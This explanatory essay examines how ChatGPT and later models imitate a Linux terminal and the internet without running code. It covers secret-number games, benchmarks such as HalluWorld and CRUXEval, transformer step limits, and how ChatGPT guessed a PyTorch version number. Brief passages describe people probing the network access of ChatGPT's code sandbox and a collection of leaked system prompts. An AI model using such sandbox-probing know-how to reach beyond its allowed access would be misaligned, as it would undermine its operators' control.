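A host can play this game perfectly without having a secret number. On each turn, it picks any number still in the set and answers as if that were the secret. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against such a host, the same as against an honest one. A perfectly coherent imagined computer could treat files the same way, and no series of commands in a single session would reveal that their contents hadn't existed from the start.

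ChatGPT fell well short of this ideal. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, it said it had picked a number, then first contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. Until then, its answers had narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, but it rejected that number when the player guessed it. At the end of four games, it named a number that conflicted with at least four of its own answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten. Five games in one language on one account are a small sample, but the transcripts are public, so anyone can check the contradictions.

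Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran larger tests. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and, in separate conversations, asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each. If a model really picks one number and answers honestly, its chances of saying yes must add up to one:

*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1

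For most models the sum was close to zero, because they almost always answered no. A few came near the ideal of one, including a small LLaMA model at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But a sum near one doesn't prove that a model has picked a number. GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

GPT-4o also favoured seven. With the randomness in its output set close to zero, it answered yes to seven in 89.5% of trials. The same text would lead to the same prediction each time even without a stored number, so this consistency doesn't show that the model had chosen one. The default folders in an imagined home directory can be stable for the same reason.

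Huang and colleagues also asked two models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of familiar things. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of its games. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. Yet when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Much of the difficulty was evidently in making the comparisons.

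In a third test, the models had to rearrange four numbers they had supposedly thought of, following a magic trick that always ends with a matching pair. The best model that answered directly succeeded 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first and can keep track of the numbers there, succeeded in all 150 attempts.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a word game. The model has to choose a secret word, and the researchers later ask it about candidate words in parallel copies of the conversation. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that adding a private memory raised consistency to as much as 100% in this game, but only to 16–20% for one model on a medical diagnosis task. Their own remedy for number games is to store the secret in ordinary computer memory and have a conventional program score the guesses, which in effect gives the chatbot a real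 disk.

### Questions about real terminal sessions

Newer models are much better at keeping track of what a transcript contains. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 529 questions about recordings of real terminal sessions in which an AI agent had worked on software tasks. The models answered questions about a session rather than imitating the terminal, so the test covers only part of what an imagined computer requires. Its advantage is that a real file system determined the correct answers.

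Each question tests for one of five kinds of failure. The largest group, 187 questions, concerns stale memory, where a model gives an outdated value instead of the latest one, much as ChatGPT did with "go". Another 110 require combining different parts of the record, such as a list of running programs and a directory listing. In 107, the record doesn't support a definite answer, but the model may give one anyway. Another 104 concern mistaken causes, and 21 test whether a model relies on what it learned about a piece of software in training instead of what the session shows.

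The researchers also sorted the questions by the skill each requires. The table gives the share of wrong answers for all questions, for those that require remembering earlier values, and for those that require recognizing the limits of the evidence.

| Model | Overall | Memory | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 5.9% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 10.2% | 5.6% | 23.1% |
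| o4-mini (reasoning) | 14.2% | 11.1% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 15.7% | 10.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 17.8% | 11.1% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 21.0% | 13.9% | 47.1% |
| GLM-5 | 26.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 34.3% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.6% | 34.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.3% | 43.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.0% | 53.7% | 63.5% |
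| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.5% | 49.1% | 73.1% |

The gap between the groups partly reflects the test conditions. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256. GPT-5.5 still answered 86.4% of the questions correctly with its reasoning switched off, compared with 94.1% in the setting used for the table. A language model also wrote the questions and rated their difficulty, and the researchers kept only the harder ones.

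Even GPT-5.5 made most of its mistakes on the uncertainty questions, where the right response is often that the record doesn't settle the matter. An imagined computer can't respond like that without dropping the imitation, because a user who opens an unseen file expects contents or an error message. A simulator therefore has to give a definite answer even when the record doesn't supply one, a habit that lowers a model's score in *HalluWorld*.

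Errors on the uncertainty questions also rose most clearly as the number of commands in a session grew. For most other kinds of question, the error rate stayed level or rose only slightly. But the researchers gave the models at most 60,000 characters and cut the middle out of longer recordings, so the results don't show how well a model handles a very long session. In an imagined computer, cutting text can destroy a file. If the only mention of the file drops out of the context window, the model has to invent the contents again, as if nobody had ever opened the file.

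## How a command's output appears when nothing is run

Many commands call for output that isn't already in the transcript. If a user enters a sum or a new program, ChatGPT has no earlier line to copy. In December 2022 it also couldn't pass the command to a processor, but it sometimes printed the right answer.

A language model can produce a command's output without running the command. It can recall the output if its training text contained it often enough. It can also compute the answer inside the network while predicting the next token, which leaves no record of the steps. Or it can write intermediate results as text and use them as it continues.

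There is no sharp line between recall and internal computation. To get 33 from Degrave's one-line program, a model could recall that six fives are thirty, but it would still have to add three. It is more useful to ask whether the model combined such pieces for a particular command or reproduced a whole answer from its training text.

### Ten primes and a stopwatch

Degrave's list of the first ten primes doesn't help to answer this, because the output would be the same whether the model tested every number for divisors or only recognized the program's purpose and ignored the rest of the code. The sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 appears in many textbooks and tutorials, so a model could print it without doing the calculation.

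He also timed the program. It took 30 seconds on his own machine but only about 10 in ChatGPT, and he remarked that for some applications the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop. But the two times measure different things. The laptop spent its 30 seconds testing numbers, using code that someone had written to be as short as possible and that was very slow. ChatGPT's time was roughly

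time to read the prompt + (tokens in the reply × time per token)

plus any wait for OpenAI's busy servers. None of this depends on how much work the program does. If Degrave had added a line that counted to a trillion before the search began, his laptop would have needed hours and ChatGPT still about ten seconds. A fast program that printed thousands of primes would have reversed the result, because ChatGPT has to generate every digit.

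### The sums in one session

The LessWrong user's log is better evidence, since he made up many of his commands as he went along. These are some of the ones that required a calculation:

| Task | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 and 7 with the calculator program `bc` | 12 | 5+7, 12 |
| Print the same sum in base 5 | 22 | 12, 32 |
| List the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain a 1 | 10 to 19, 21 | 11, 17, 21 |
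| List the numbers from 1 to 22 that contain a 1 | 1, 10 to 19, 21 | 1, 11, 21 |
| Sort the single line "a x b i" | a x b i | a, b, i, x on separate lines |
| Count the lines, words and bytes in "Ho Ho" | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Count the same for "cde" | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Count the same for "xyz" | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Run a loop that counts down from 6 and skips one number | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
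| Run the same loop from 7 | 7, 5, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3 |

Most of the wrong answers look reasonable. In base 5, twelve is two fives and two ones, so ChatGPT got the last digit right and the first one wrong. Every number it listed contains a 1, but its first search missed eight of the eleven it should have found. The second search covered all the same numbers but left out 17, which the first had listed, so the two answers contradict each other. The `sort` command arranges lines, and there was only one, but ChatGPT sorted the letters, as someone who knew only the command's name might expect.

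The loop is more revealing. It starts with *x* at 6 and *y* at 1. On each pass it prints *x* unless *y* is zero, then subtracts one from both, and it stops when *x* reaches 2. Since *y* is zero only on the second pass, the loop should skip 5. ChatGPT skipped 6 instead and printed an ordinary countdown. The length of the calculation can't explain this error, because the first number should have been the easiest: the program prints the starting value before changing anything. ChatGPT more likely fell back on a familiar sequence. The user ran the loop again and got the same wrong answer, but ChatGPT could have copied it from the first run.

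ChatGPT's best result was the "go go" it printed after the user changed every "h" in his "ho ho" program to a "g". Recall alone hardly explains this, because the training text is unlikely to have contained that program with that substitution, and the altered code had never appeared on the screen. ChatGPT had to find the phrase inside the program and apply the change to it. The test would have been stronger if the result had been a nonsense phrase, because "go go" is common and a model might favour it anyway. The substitution is also easy to compute, since each letter can be changed independently.

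The user also asked for a calendar of 1926. ChatGPT gave every month the right number of days and started ten of the twelve on the right weekday. It started March on a Tuesday, a day late, though its February had ended on a Sunday. It also started December on a Tuesday, a day early, though its November had ended on a Tuesday. A program that worked forward from the March mistake would have started April on a Friday. ChatGPT correctly started it on a Thursday, so it can't have derived each month from the one before.

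The model might have reproduced each month separately from a calendar for another year. Dates fell on the same weekdays in 2010 and 2021 as in 1926, and calendars for those years are common online. The model could also have calculated each month's first weekday independently, and the log fits both explanations.

ChatGPT repeatedly miscounted. It had reported one byte too many for "hi there", but later listings gave files containing "hi" and "howdy" sizes of 2 and 5 bytes, each one too few, because it left out the character that ends the line. It gave a compiled program a size of 15 bytes, when a real one takes thousands. Earlier it had listed 56 programs in the `/bin` folder. When the user counted them with `wc`, ChatGPT reported 179 lines and 1,378 words, although a listing with one name per line should have as many words as lines. This may be partly because a whole word can be a single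 token, so the model needs to have learned how many letters the word contains.

### What fits between two tokens

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works from the results of the one below. This limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence before it has to produce a token. If there are *L* layers and each can do at most *c* steps one after another, the limit is

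*c* × *L*

A program that runs a loop a million times performs at least a million steps, each of which may need the result of the one before. To predict the output in one pass, the network needs a shortcut. Some problems have one. Trained models, for example, worked out the result of a series of rearrangements by combining them in groups. For many other programs, nobody knows a shortcut that would fit in one pass.

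Writing out the steps relaxes the limit. After each token, the network runs again from the first layer, and it can now read what it has just written. If it writes *T* tokens of working before it starts its answer, the limit becomes

*c* × *L* × (*T* + 1)

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve in one pass only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If it can write a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results are about what some choice of weights could do, and training may not find those weights.

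*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows how the writing helps by constructing a network that has a group of attention heads, the units that look up earlier text, for each line of a program. After each step, the network writes the memory values that have changed into the transcript, and the attention heads retrieve them when a later step uses them, so the text serves as the computer's memory. In 2023, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues found another way around the limit in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. They put a constant number of layers in a loop, with the instructions and memory in the input, and showed that this could emulate a simple computer.

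Degrave had told ChatGPT not to write explanations, so it couldn't write out its steps, and it had no private space for reasoning. It could use only the intermediate results that appeared in the program's output, such as the numbers in a countdown.

Researchers already knew that writing out the steps helps models predict what code will do. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained transformers to trace a Python function by writing down which line came next and what the variables contained, a method they called scratchpad tracing. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked better than predicting the function's output directly. It also describes a later version in which the model updates a single scratchpad, which made predictions more accurate than writing a complete trace.

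### How well models predict a program's output

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, a standard test of whether a language model can predict a program's output without running it. They had a language model write short Python functions and inputs for them, and ran the functions to get the correct outputs. They selected 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without taking notes. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

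GPT-4 made some of its mistakes on very simple functions. One function removes any "a"s from the end of a word and then any "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", it should return "xxxxaa", because the "a"s aren't at the end when the first step runs. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the order of the steps didn't matter.

Models that were better at writing code weren't always better at predicting what it does. WizardCoder and Phind scored over 20% higher than Code Llama, the model they were based on, in a test of writing programs, but showed no comparable improvement in *CRUXEval*. Further training on code still seems to help with prediction. In *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), the code-specialized versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 matched or beat the general versions on a set of 200 *CRUXEval* questions at every size from 1.5 billion weights upward.

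Models can inflate their scores by recalling answers. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) uses a variant of the test that keeps the programs but changes their inputs, and the new answers come from running the code. Models that are close to perfect on the original questions do much worse on these. A model that had worked through the original programs should have been able to handle a new input of the same type.

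Meta trained its Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), to follow programs as they run. The model has 32 billion weights and learned from traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace gives the values of the function's variables, the next line of code, and the values after that line runs. An ellipsis replaces variables that stay the same, so the model is trained to predict what each line changes. The model scored 94.3% on output prediction in *CRUXEval*.

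Beck and colleagues extended this into a neural debugger. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. The neural version predicts what the programmer would see, and can jump to that line without writing the steps in between. The 32-billion-weight version predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main debugger commands, and scored 83.2% on *CRUXEval* outputs. But the limit on serial steps applies again when the model jumps over a long loop, so it needs a shortcut or has to guess.

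*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment from Meta's project. Adding Python traces to the training of a model with 8 billion weights raised its *CRUXEval* output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its success rate at fixing bugs in real software barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%, so predicting what code does appears to be a separate skill.

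The same paper provides a harder test, with 400 cases from 371 programs in Python and C++. Each case has a short run and a long run of the same program. Without running code or using other tools, the models predict what each run prints and what selected variables contain at one point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among completed responses.

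| Model | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
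| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, so these scores don't show the current limit. Across all four kinds of question, 74.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's completed responses were correct with high reasoning, compared with 25.2% with minimal reasoning. This difference is consistent with the idea that written steps let a model do more work in sequence, although the providers' settings differ and may change other things too.

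Longer runs usually made the task harder. In 2,397 comparisons using Python programs, the models got the short run right and the long one wrong 528 times, and did the reverse 147 times. But a new input changes the numbers and the path through the program as well as the number of steps, so length may not be the only cause. One program, from a library for analysing networks, was too difficult for almost every model. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered at most 6 of the 120 questions about it, and no other setting did better.

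Even a correct answer to a long run doesn't prove that a model followed every step. In the paper's main example, a program reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. The long run uses "01" repeated 501 times, and the answer is 251,502. After *k* repetitions, the total turns out to be

*k*(*k* + 1)

A model that works through the first few repetitions could spot this pattern and calculate 501 × 502 instead of working through all 1,002. Shortcuts like this might help explain why models correctly predict the final output more often than the variables after the loop. But the questions about variables also use altered code and require a different answer format, which could explain some of the difference.

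The older test, *CRUXEval*, is easy for a model with access to a real computer. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2, working as an agent that could run code, solved all 1,600 tasks in less than five minutes each, including those that ask for an input instead of an output.

### The fixed text and the gaps

Shell output often combines fixed wording with values that change. *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* compares 18.7 million recorded outputs to find text that stays the same from one machine to another, and stores that text as templates. A small program component chooses a template for each command, and a language model fills the gaps. If a command reports a file's size as `size=128`, the template supplies `size=` and the model supplies only `128`.

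The five language models are tiny by current standards, with about 60 to 600 million weights, and the researchers trained them on a million commands from one particular machine. The models see only the current command, so everything they know about that machine has to be in their weights. The researchers scored each output *ŷ* against the real output *y* with

1 − *d*(*y*, *ŷ*) / max(|*y*|, |*ŷ*|)

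where *d* is the number of single-character changes that would turn one into the other and the vertical bars denote length. The models averaged 0.789 when they wrote the whole output and 0.808 with templates. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.488 with only a written description of the machine, so it had a much harder task.

Longer gaps were harder to fill. With the best available template, and counting only the text the models wrote, the average score fell from 0.860 for outputs with 1 to 16 characters missing to 0.510 for those with more than 256. The measure can also give a high score to an output that gets the needed number wrong. If the model wrote 129 for the file size instead of 128, the complete output would still score 0.89, because eight of its nine characters, including the newline, would be right.

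### Working before printing

Newer simulators can work out an answer in hidden text and then print only what the terminal would show. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* write a reasoning trace before each output, and the Qwen Team examined 129 of these traces.

In one session, the model saw the contents of a file and several turns later had to predict the output of `wc -c`, which counts bytes. It counted letter by letter in its reasoning, including the invisible characters that end each line, and got the correct total of 53. ChatGPT had failed at a much shorter version of this task, counting nine bytes as ten.

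In another trace, the model worked out how a failure would affect several programs. The command asked a local web server for data and passed the reply to a Python tool that formats JSON, a common way of writing structured data. Node.js, the software needed to run the server, wasn't installed, so the model reasoned that the server had never started and nothing was listening for the request. The request would fail, but an option in the command would keep it from printing an error. The Python tool would then receive empty input and report that it wasn't valid JSON. The network didn't have to work out all six steps in one pass, because the trace recorded each conclusion for use in the next step.

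The model also corrected itself often. The team counted 1,347 uses of "Wait!" in the 129 traces, with an average of 16.9 per terminal trace and 56 in one software-task trace. Some marked a real revision about a format or a fact, but the count doesn't show how often the revision was an improvement.

In one case, the model kept to the right output format but didn't make up values it couldn't calculate. The program used NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to generate random numbers after setting the seed to 42. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so there is a correct output, but working it out by hand takes a very long series of exact operations. The team describes the values as unknowable, which is true only for a simulator that can't run the generator. The model might even have recalled a few of them, since 42 is the usual seed in tutorials and many of those print the results.

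Some outputs can be consistent with each other even if the simulator never does the calculation behind them. The simulator gave identical files identical SHA-256 hashes, the long codes that programs compute from a file's contents to check whether it has changed. It only had to repeat the code when the files matched. Computing the correct code would require dozens of rounds of exact arithmetic, even for a short file.

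The traces come from selected demonstrations, so they show what the model can do but not how often. A trace may also leave out some of what happens inside the network. Even so, the letter-by-letter count is much better evidence of computation than a bare "53", because a reader can check each step.

### Programs that run inside a transformer

A transformer can also execute a program exactly if someone sets its weights for that purpose. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a system that the company Percepta built this way. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set to which programs in C and other languages can be compiled. To add 3 and 5, the transformer writes 3, then 5, then 8, then a token that outputs the 8, and halts. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The network has only seven layers, but it can run for millions of steps because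 it writes down the result of each one.

The system has no memory that it can overwrite, so it finds stored values by looking back through its own text. Attention does this by comparing a query with a key for each earlier entry and choosing the one with the highest score. Percepta's keys and queries consist of two numbers each. An entry for memory location *j* has the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a request for location *i* has the query (*i*, 1). Multiplying them gives

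2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

which is highest when *j* equals *i*, so the lookup finds the right location.

Ordinary attention compares each query with every earlier token, which becomes slow in a long run. With two-number keys, each lookup becomes a geometric search, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. For a million tokens, a lookup takes on the order of 20 steps instead of a million comparisons. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and a solution to a famously difficult Sudoku in under three minutes. A conventional program on a laptop can solve such a puzzle in well under a second.

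Unlike ChatGPT's terminal, Percepta's interpreter is an emulator, so if the Sudoku program is correct, the transformer's answer is too. Both systems generate their output one token at a time, so the difference is in their weights. Percepta's interpreter would have printed 6, 4, 3 for the LessWrong user's loop. But it would have nothing to print for `ls` unless someone supplied the files, because it hasn't learned what a Linux computer usually contains.

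Others have since tried to build exact computation into trained language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds exact circuits to the weights of models including IBM's Granite 4.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, without further training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists related projects that compile processors into small Qwen models, and one, qwenFS, that compiles in a file system.

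## The imagined internet and the chatbot found inside it

A program's output depends on its code and its input, so a model that works through every step can get it right. The output of a network command also depends on another computer, and the transcript doesn't show how quickly the BBC's server will answer or what a company has put on its website that morning. For these commands, ChatGPT had to combine what it had learned about typical replies with details it made up.

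### Four network commands

Degrave used `ping`, a version lookup, Lynx and `curl`, which fetches and prints whatever is at a web address. In each case, a model can learn part of the reply from its training text but has to invent the rest.

| Command | What a model can know | What it has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| `ping` | The layout of the reply, perhaps a famous site's numeric address | Whether the site answers, and how fast |
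| Version lookup | The releases in its training text | The newest release |
| Lynx | What companies usually put on such a page | The current text of the page |
| `curl` | The syntax of web pages and of JSON replies | What a particular server sends back |

LangChain's replay includes the full text of the model's replies. When the user pinged `bbc.com`, the model printed a numeric address, three ping replies and a summary. All three listed a time of exactly 14.945 milliseconds, which a real network would almost never produce. The summary was still consistent with those times, giving the minimum, average and maximum as 14.945 and the standard deviation as 0.000.

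LangChain had set the randomness to zero, which helps to explain the repetition. The program always chose the most probable token, and after one line with 14.945, the most probable next line evidently had the same number. Because the times were identical, their average was also the same number and required no calculation. The layout was wrong for a Linux machine, because the replies are numbered from zero, as on a Mac, while the usual Linux version of `ping` starts at one.

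Another early user hid a `ping` command in base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and told ChatGPT to decode and run it. The output looked convincing for Google, a less well-known site and a nonsense address, but this showed only that the format was right. On a real network, a nonsense name would normally produce an error, and ChatGPT had no directory to check whether an obscure name existed.

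The same user had ChatGPT start a web server and then fetch a page from it. This is the easiest kind of network command to imitate, because both ends of the connection are on the imagined machine. If the user has already created the page, the model can copy it from the transcript.

In LangChain's replay, the model used Lynx to open DeepMind's careers page. The page described the company as world-leading and its mission as solving intelligence, DeepMind's well-known slogan. It invited readers to explore the current openings but listed none. The model would have had to guess any job titles, though it may have left them out only because it wrote a short page. WebSim later turned this kind of guessing into a product that generates whole websites from their addresses. Newer simulators still score low at imitating search engines, where almost everything in the reply depends on outside content.

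The `curl` command requested OpenAI's chat page, and the model wrote a short web page in correct HTML. The page told visitors to type a message "in the box below", but the code contained no box. When the user sent a question to the same address in JSON, under the label `message`, the model replied in JSON under the label `response`. OpenAI's real site required people to log in, so a request without a login would not have got an answer.

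### Getting a connection

One LessWrong user couldn't get the imagined machine online. The user's girlfriend had the same trouble until she looked up a site's IP address herself and told the machine to connect to that instead of the site's name.

On a real computer, a numeric address can work when the service that translates names into addresses has failed but the network is fine. ChatGPT had no network, so the trick probably worked by changing what kind of text was likely to come next. People on technical forums often try a numeric address after a failed lookup, and in their logs it often works.

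ChatGPT's hidden instructions also made a failed `ping` plausible. Rickard (2023), in *A List of Leaked System Prompts*, reproduces the instructions that OpenAI put at the start of conversations, from a copy dated 1 December 2022. They named the chatbot Assistant, gave the current date and a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and described browsing as disabled. A failed `ping` is consistent with disabled browsing, but the command succeeds in most of the terminal logs where people use it. Because both outputs were plausible, different users could easily get different results.

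The real computers that ChatGPT later received have less access to the internet than the one it imagined for Degrave. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes finding the IP address of the system that was sending requests into the sandbox and trying to connect to it on several likely ports. Every attempt failed, and the article concludes that there was basically no outside access. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reports slightly more access. Ordinary code still can't make web requests, so a program that seems to reach the BBC is more suspicious than one that fails. However, the installers `pip` and `npm` can fetch software through OpenAI's own relays, and a special tool can download some public files.

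### PyTorch 1.12.1

Degrave typed a command to look up the latest PyTorch release on GitHub, and ChatGPT printed 1.12.1. That version came out on 5 August 2022, eleven months after ChatGPT's stated knowledge cutoff. Degrave called this remarkable and joked that the machine was in an alternative universe.

The version number was also out of date. PyTorch (2022) announced version 1.13 on 28 October, five weeks before the session, and a machine with a real internet connection would have found it. ChatGPT therefore did not look the answer up online, but this does not explain how it got a version number from the previous summer.

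ChatGPT might have learned the version number from later training data. Hackaday suggested this, writing that the number dated from the summer, "when the model was trained". But OpenAI stated that the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, before version 1.12.1 existed. If ChatGPT did learn the number in training, it must have done so during the further training that turned this model into a chatbot. The people who wrote and ranked conversations for that training could have mentioned recent facts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a stated cutoff may cover only the first round of training, and that data on user preferences may add a little later information.

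ChatGPT might instead have extrapolated the version number from PyTorch's release pace, since its hidden instructions included the date. In September 2021 the newest versions were 1.9 and its small update 1.9.1, and PyTorch released a new main version about every four months after that. At that pace, there would be about four more versions in the eighteen months after 1.9, which gives 1.13. The guess of 1.12.1 is close, and the final 1 is plausible because PyTorch often follows a main version with a small correction.

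Chance could also have played a part. The string 1.12.1 was in use long before PyTorch reached it, for example as a 2017 version of the video game Minecraft. If ten or so versions were plausible outputs for ChatGPT, some users would have got 1.12.1 by luck, and a user who got a real future version was more likely to mention it than one who got 1.9.

One reply can shift the balance between memory and guessing, but not by much:

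*P*(memory | 1.12.1) / *P*(guess | 1.12.1) = [*P*(1.12.1 | memory) / *P*(1.12.1 | guess)] × [*P*(memory) / *P*(guess)]

Suppose a model that had memorised the release would print it 60% of the time, and a model that was guessing would print it 10% of the time. Degrave's result would then multiply the odds of memory over guessing by six. Someone who initially thought a guess was ten times as likely would still favour a guess. These percentages are illustrative. The real ones are unknown because Degrave reported only one lookup.

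Repeating the lookup in many new conversations would have supplied these percentages. With 100 conversations, the standard error of an estimated percentage is at most five points, so 60% and 10% would be easy to tell apart. The other answers would also have been informative.

| Explanation | Answers in repeated lookups | Effect of changing the date in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of later data | Mostly 1.12.1 or other real versions | Little or none |
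| Extrapolation | Various numbers near 1.13, including versions that never existed | Later dates give higher numbers |
| A lucky draw | Mostly older versions, with 1.12.1 only occasionally | Depends on how the model guesses |

PyTorch's developers never released version 1.11.1, so a model that printed that number as readily as 1.12.1 would almost certainly be extrapolating. A user could also have asked what version 1.12.1 changed. Among other things, it fixed a 25% slowdown in calculating Hessians (tables of second derivatives), a detail nobody could infer from a sequence of version numbers.

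LangChain's replay is slight evidence that the guess depends on the date. Its model printed version 1.8.1. The prompt didn't include the real date, but the graphics card report from two commands earlier, which the model could still see, had shown 15 May 2021. Version 1.9 came out on 15 June, so 1.8.1 fits the imagined date. The model may have used that date, or both details may have been common in its training text.

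### What ChatGPT knew about 2022

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT picked up facts from after its stated cutoff. Semafor's *ChatGPT knows Elon Musk is Twitter’s CEO* describes a conversation in which the chatbot named Musk as Twitter's chief executive "as of my knowledge cutoff in 2021", although Musk took over in late 2022. When the reporter questioned this, ChatGPT apologized and correctly named the two people who had held the job in 2021. It also said that Queen Elizabeth II had died and Charles had succeeded her. But it named Jair Bolsonaro as Brazil's president, although he had lost the election in October 2022.

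The answer about Musk is the strongest of these, because the Queen's successor had been predictable for decades, while few people in 2021 would have predicted Musk's new job. The gaps would be expected if a few recent facts had entered through conversations with trainers. Still, Semafor published its article after Musk had taken over, and OpenAI may have updated the chatbot since Degrave's session. A model trained on one of the year's biggest news stories also may not have been trained on anything about a minor software release.

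Later studies have found that stated cutoffs are unreliable. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates cutoffs separately for each source of text, such as Wikipedia, and finds that many differ drastically from the reported date. One reason is that the date of a large collection of web pages may not match the dates of the pages in it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that the training data of xAI's model Grok-4 ran until at least late 2024, but the model's stated cutoff was November 2023. ChatGPT's stated cutoff of September 2021 was even weaker evidence, since the model could copy the date from its hidden instructions. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Different results* says that the instructions for a later version included the same cutoff and an automatically inserted date.

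Telling a model its training cutoff can also affect which facts it gives. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, had met in 2023. The model, whose official cutoff was October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which the governments had announced only on 8 November. Degrave's instruction may have had a similar effect. A chatbot that has learned to deny any knowledge of 2022 might still print a 2022 version number when imitating a terminal, because terminals don't print disclaimers about being out of date.

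But Paleka and colleagues couldn't rule out a lucky guess in their example. In October, the press had already discussed a possible November visit, and the 15th may have seemed the most likely day. Version numbers can also be guessed, because they follow a pattern. Death dates are much harder to guess. Mazur (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff*, planned to ask OpenAI's models repeatedly about 168 celebrities who had died between January 2022 and August 2023. A model that keeps giving the right date for someone's death has almost certainly learned it from text written after the death.

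ChatGPT seems at least as likely to have guessed Degrave's version number from the date as to have remembered it. Guessing required only older version numbers and the date in its context, while remembering required a minor release to be mentioned in the data from the last stage of training. OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 chatbot, so outsiders can't rerun the lookup to check.

### The chatbot at OpenAI's address

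The page at OpenAI's chat address described Assistant as a large language model trained by OpenAI, and Degrave noted that ChatGPT also called itself Assistant. He concluded that ChatGPT understood that a model like itself might be found at that address, and inferred that it should answer messages sent there as it would answer messages sent directly to it.

OpenAI had opened the site only three days earlier, so ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned what was there from its training text. But the address contains "chat" and "openai", and OpenAI was already well known for language models in 2021, so anyone who knew this could guess that the page offered a chatbot. The model in LangChain's replay made this guess and called the site "OpenAI Chat", a place to talk to the company's AI models.

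The name Assistant was in ChatGPT's hidden instructions, though not in the address. Rickard's copy of the instructions begins "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI", which closely matches what Degrave found on the page. ChatGPT could have copied the description from these instructions, which were at the top of its transcript. It also tended to use this phrase, as OpenAI had admitted at launch.

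LangChain's replay complicates this explanation a little. Its prompt opened with the same sentence about Assistant, but the imagined page didn't mention the name. ChatGPT's training may have made the phrase more likely, or the two models may have written different pages by chance.

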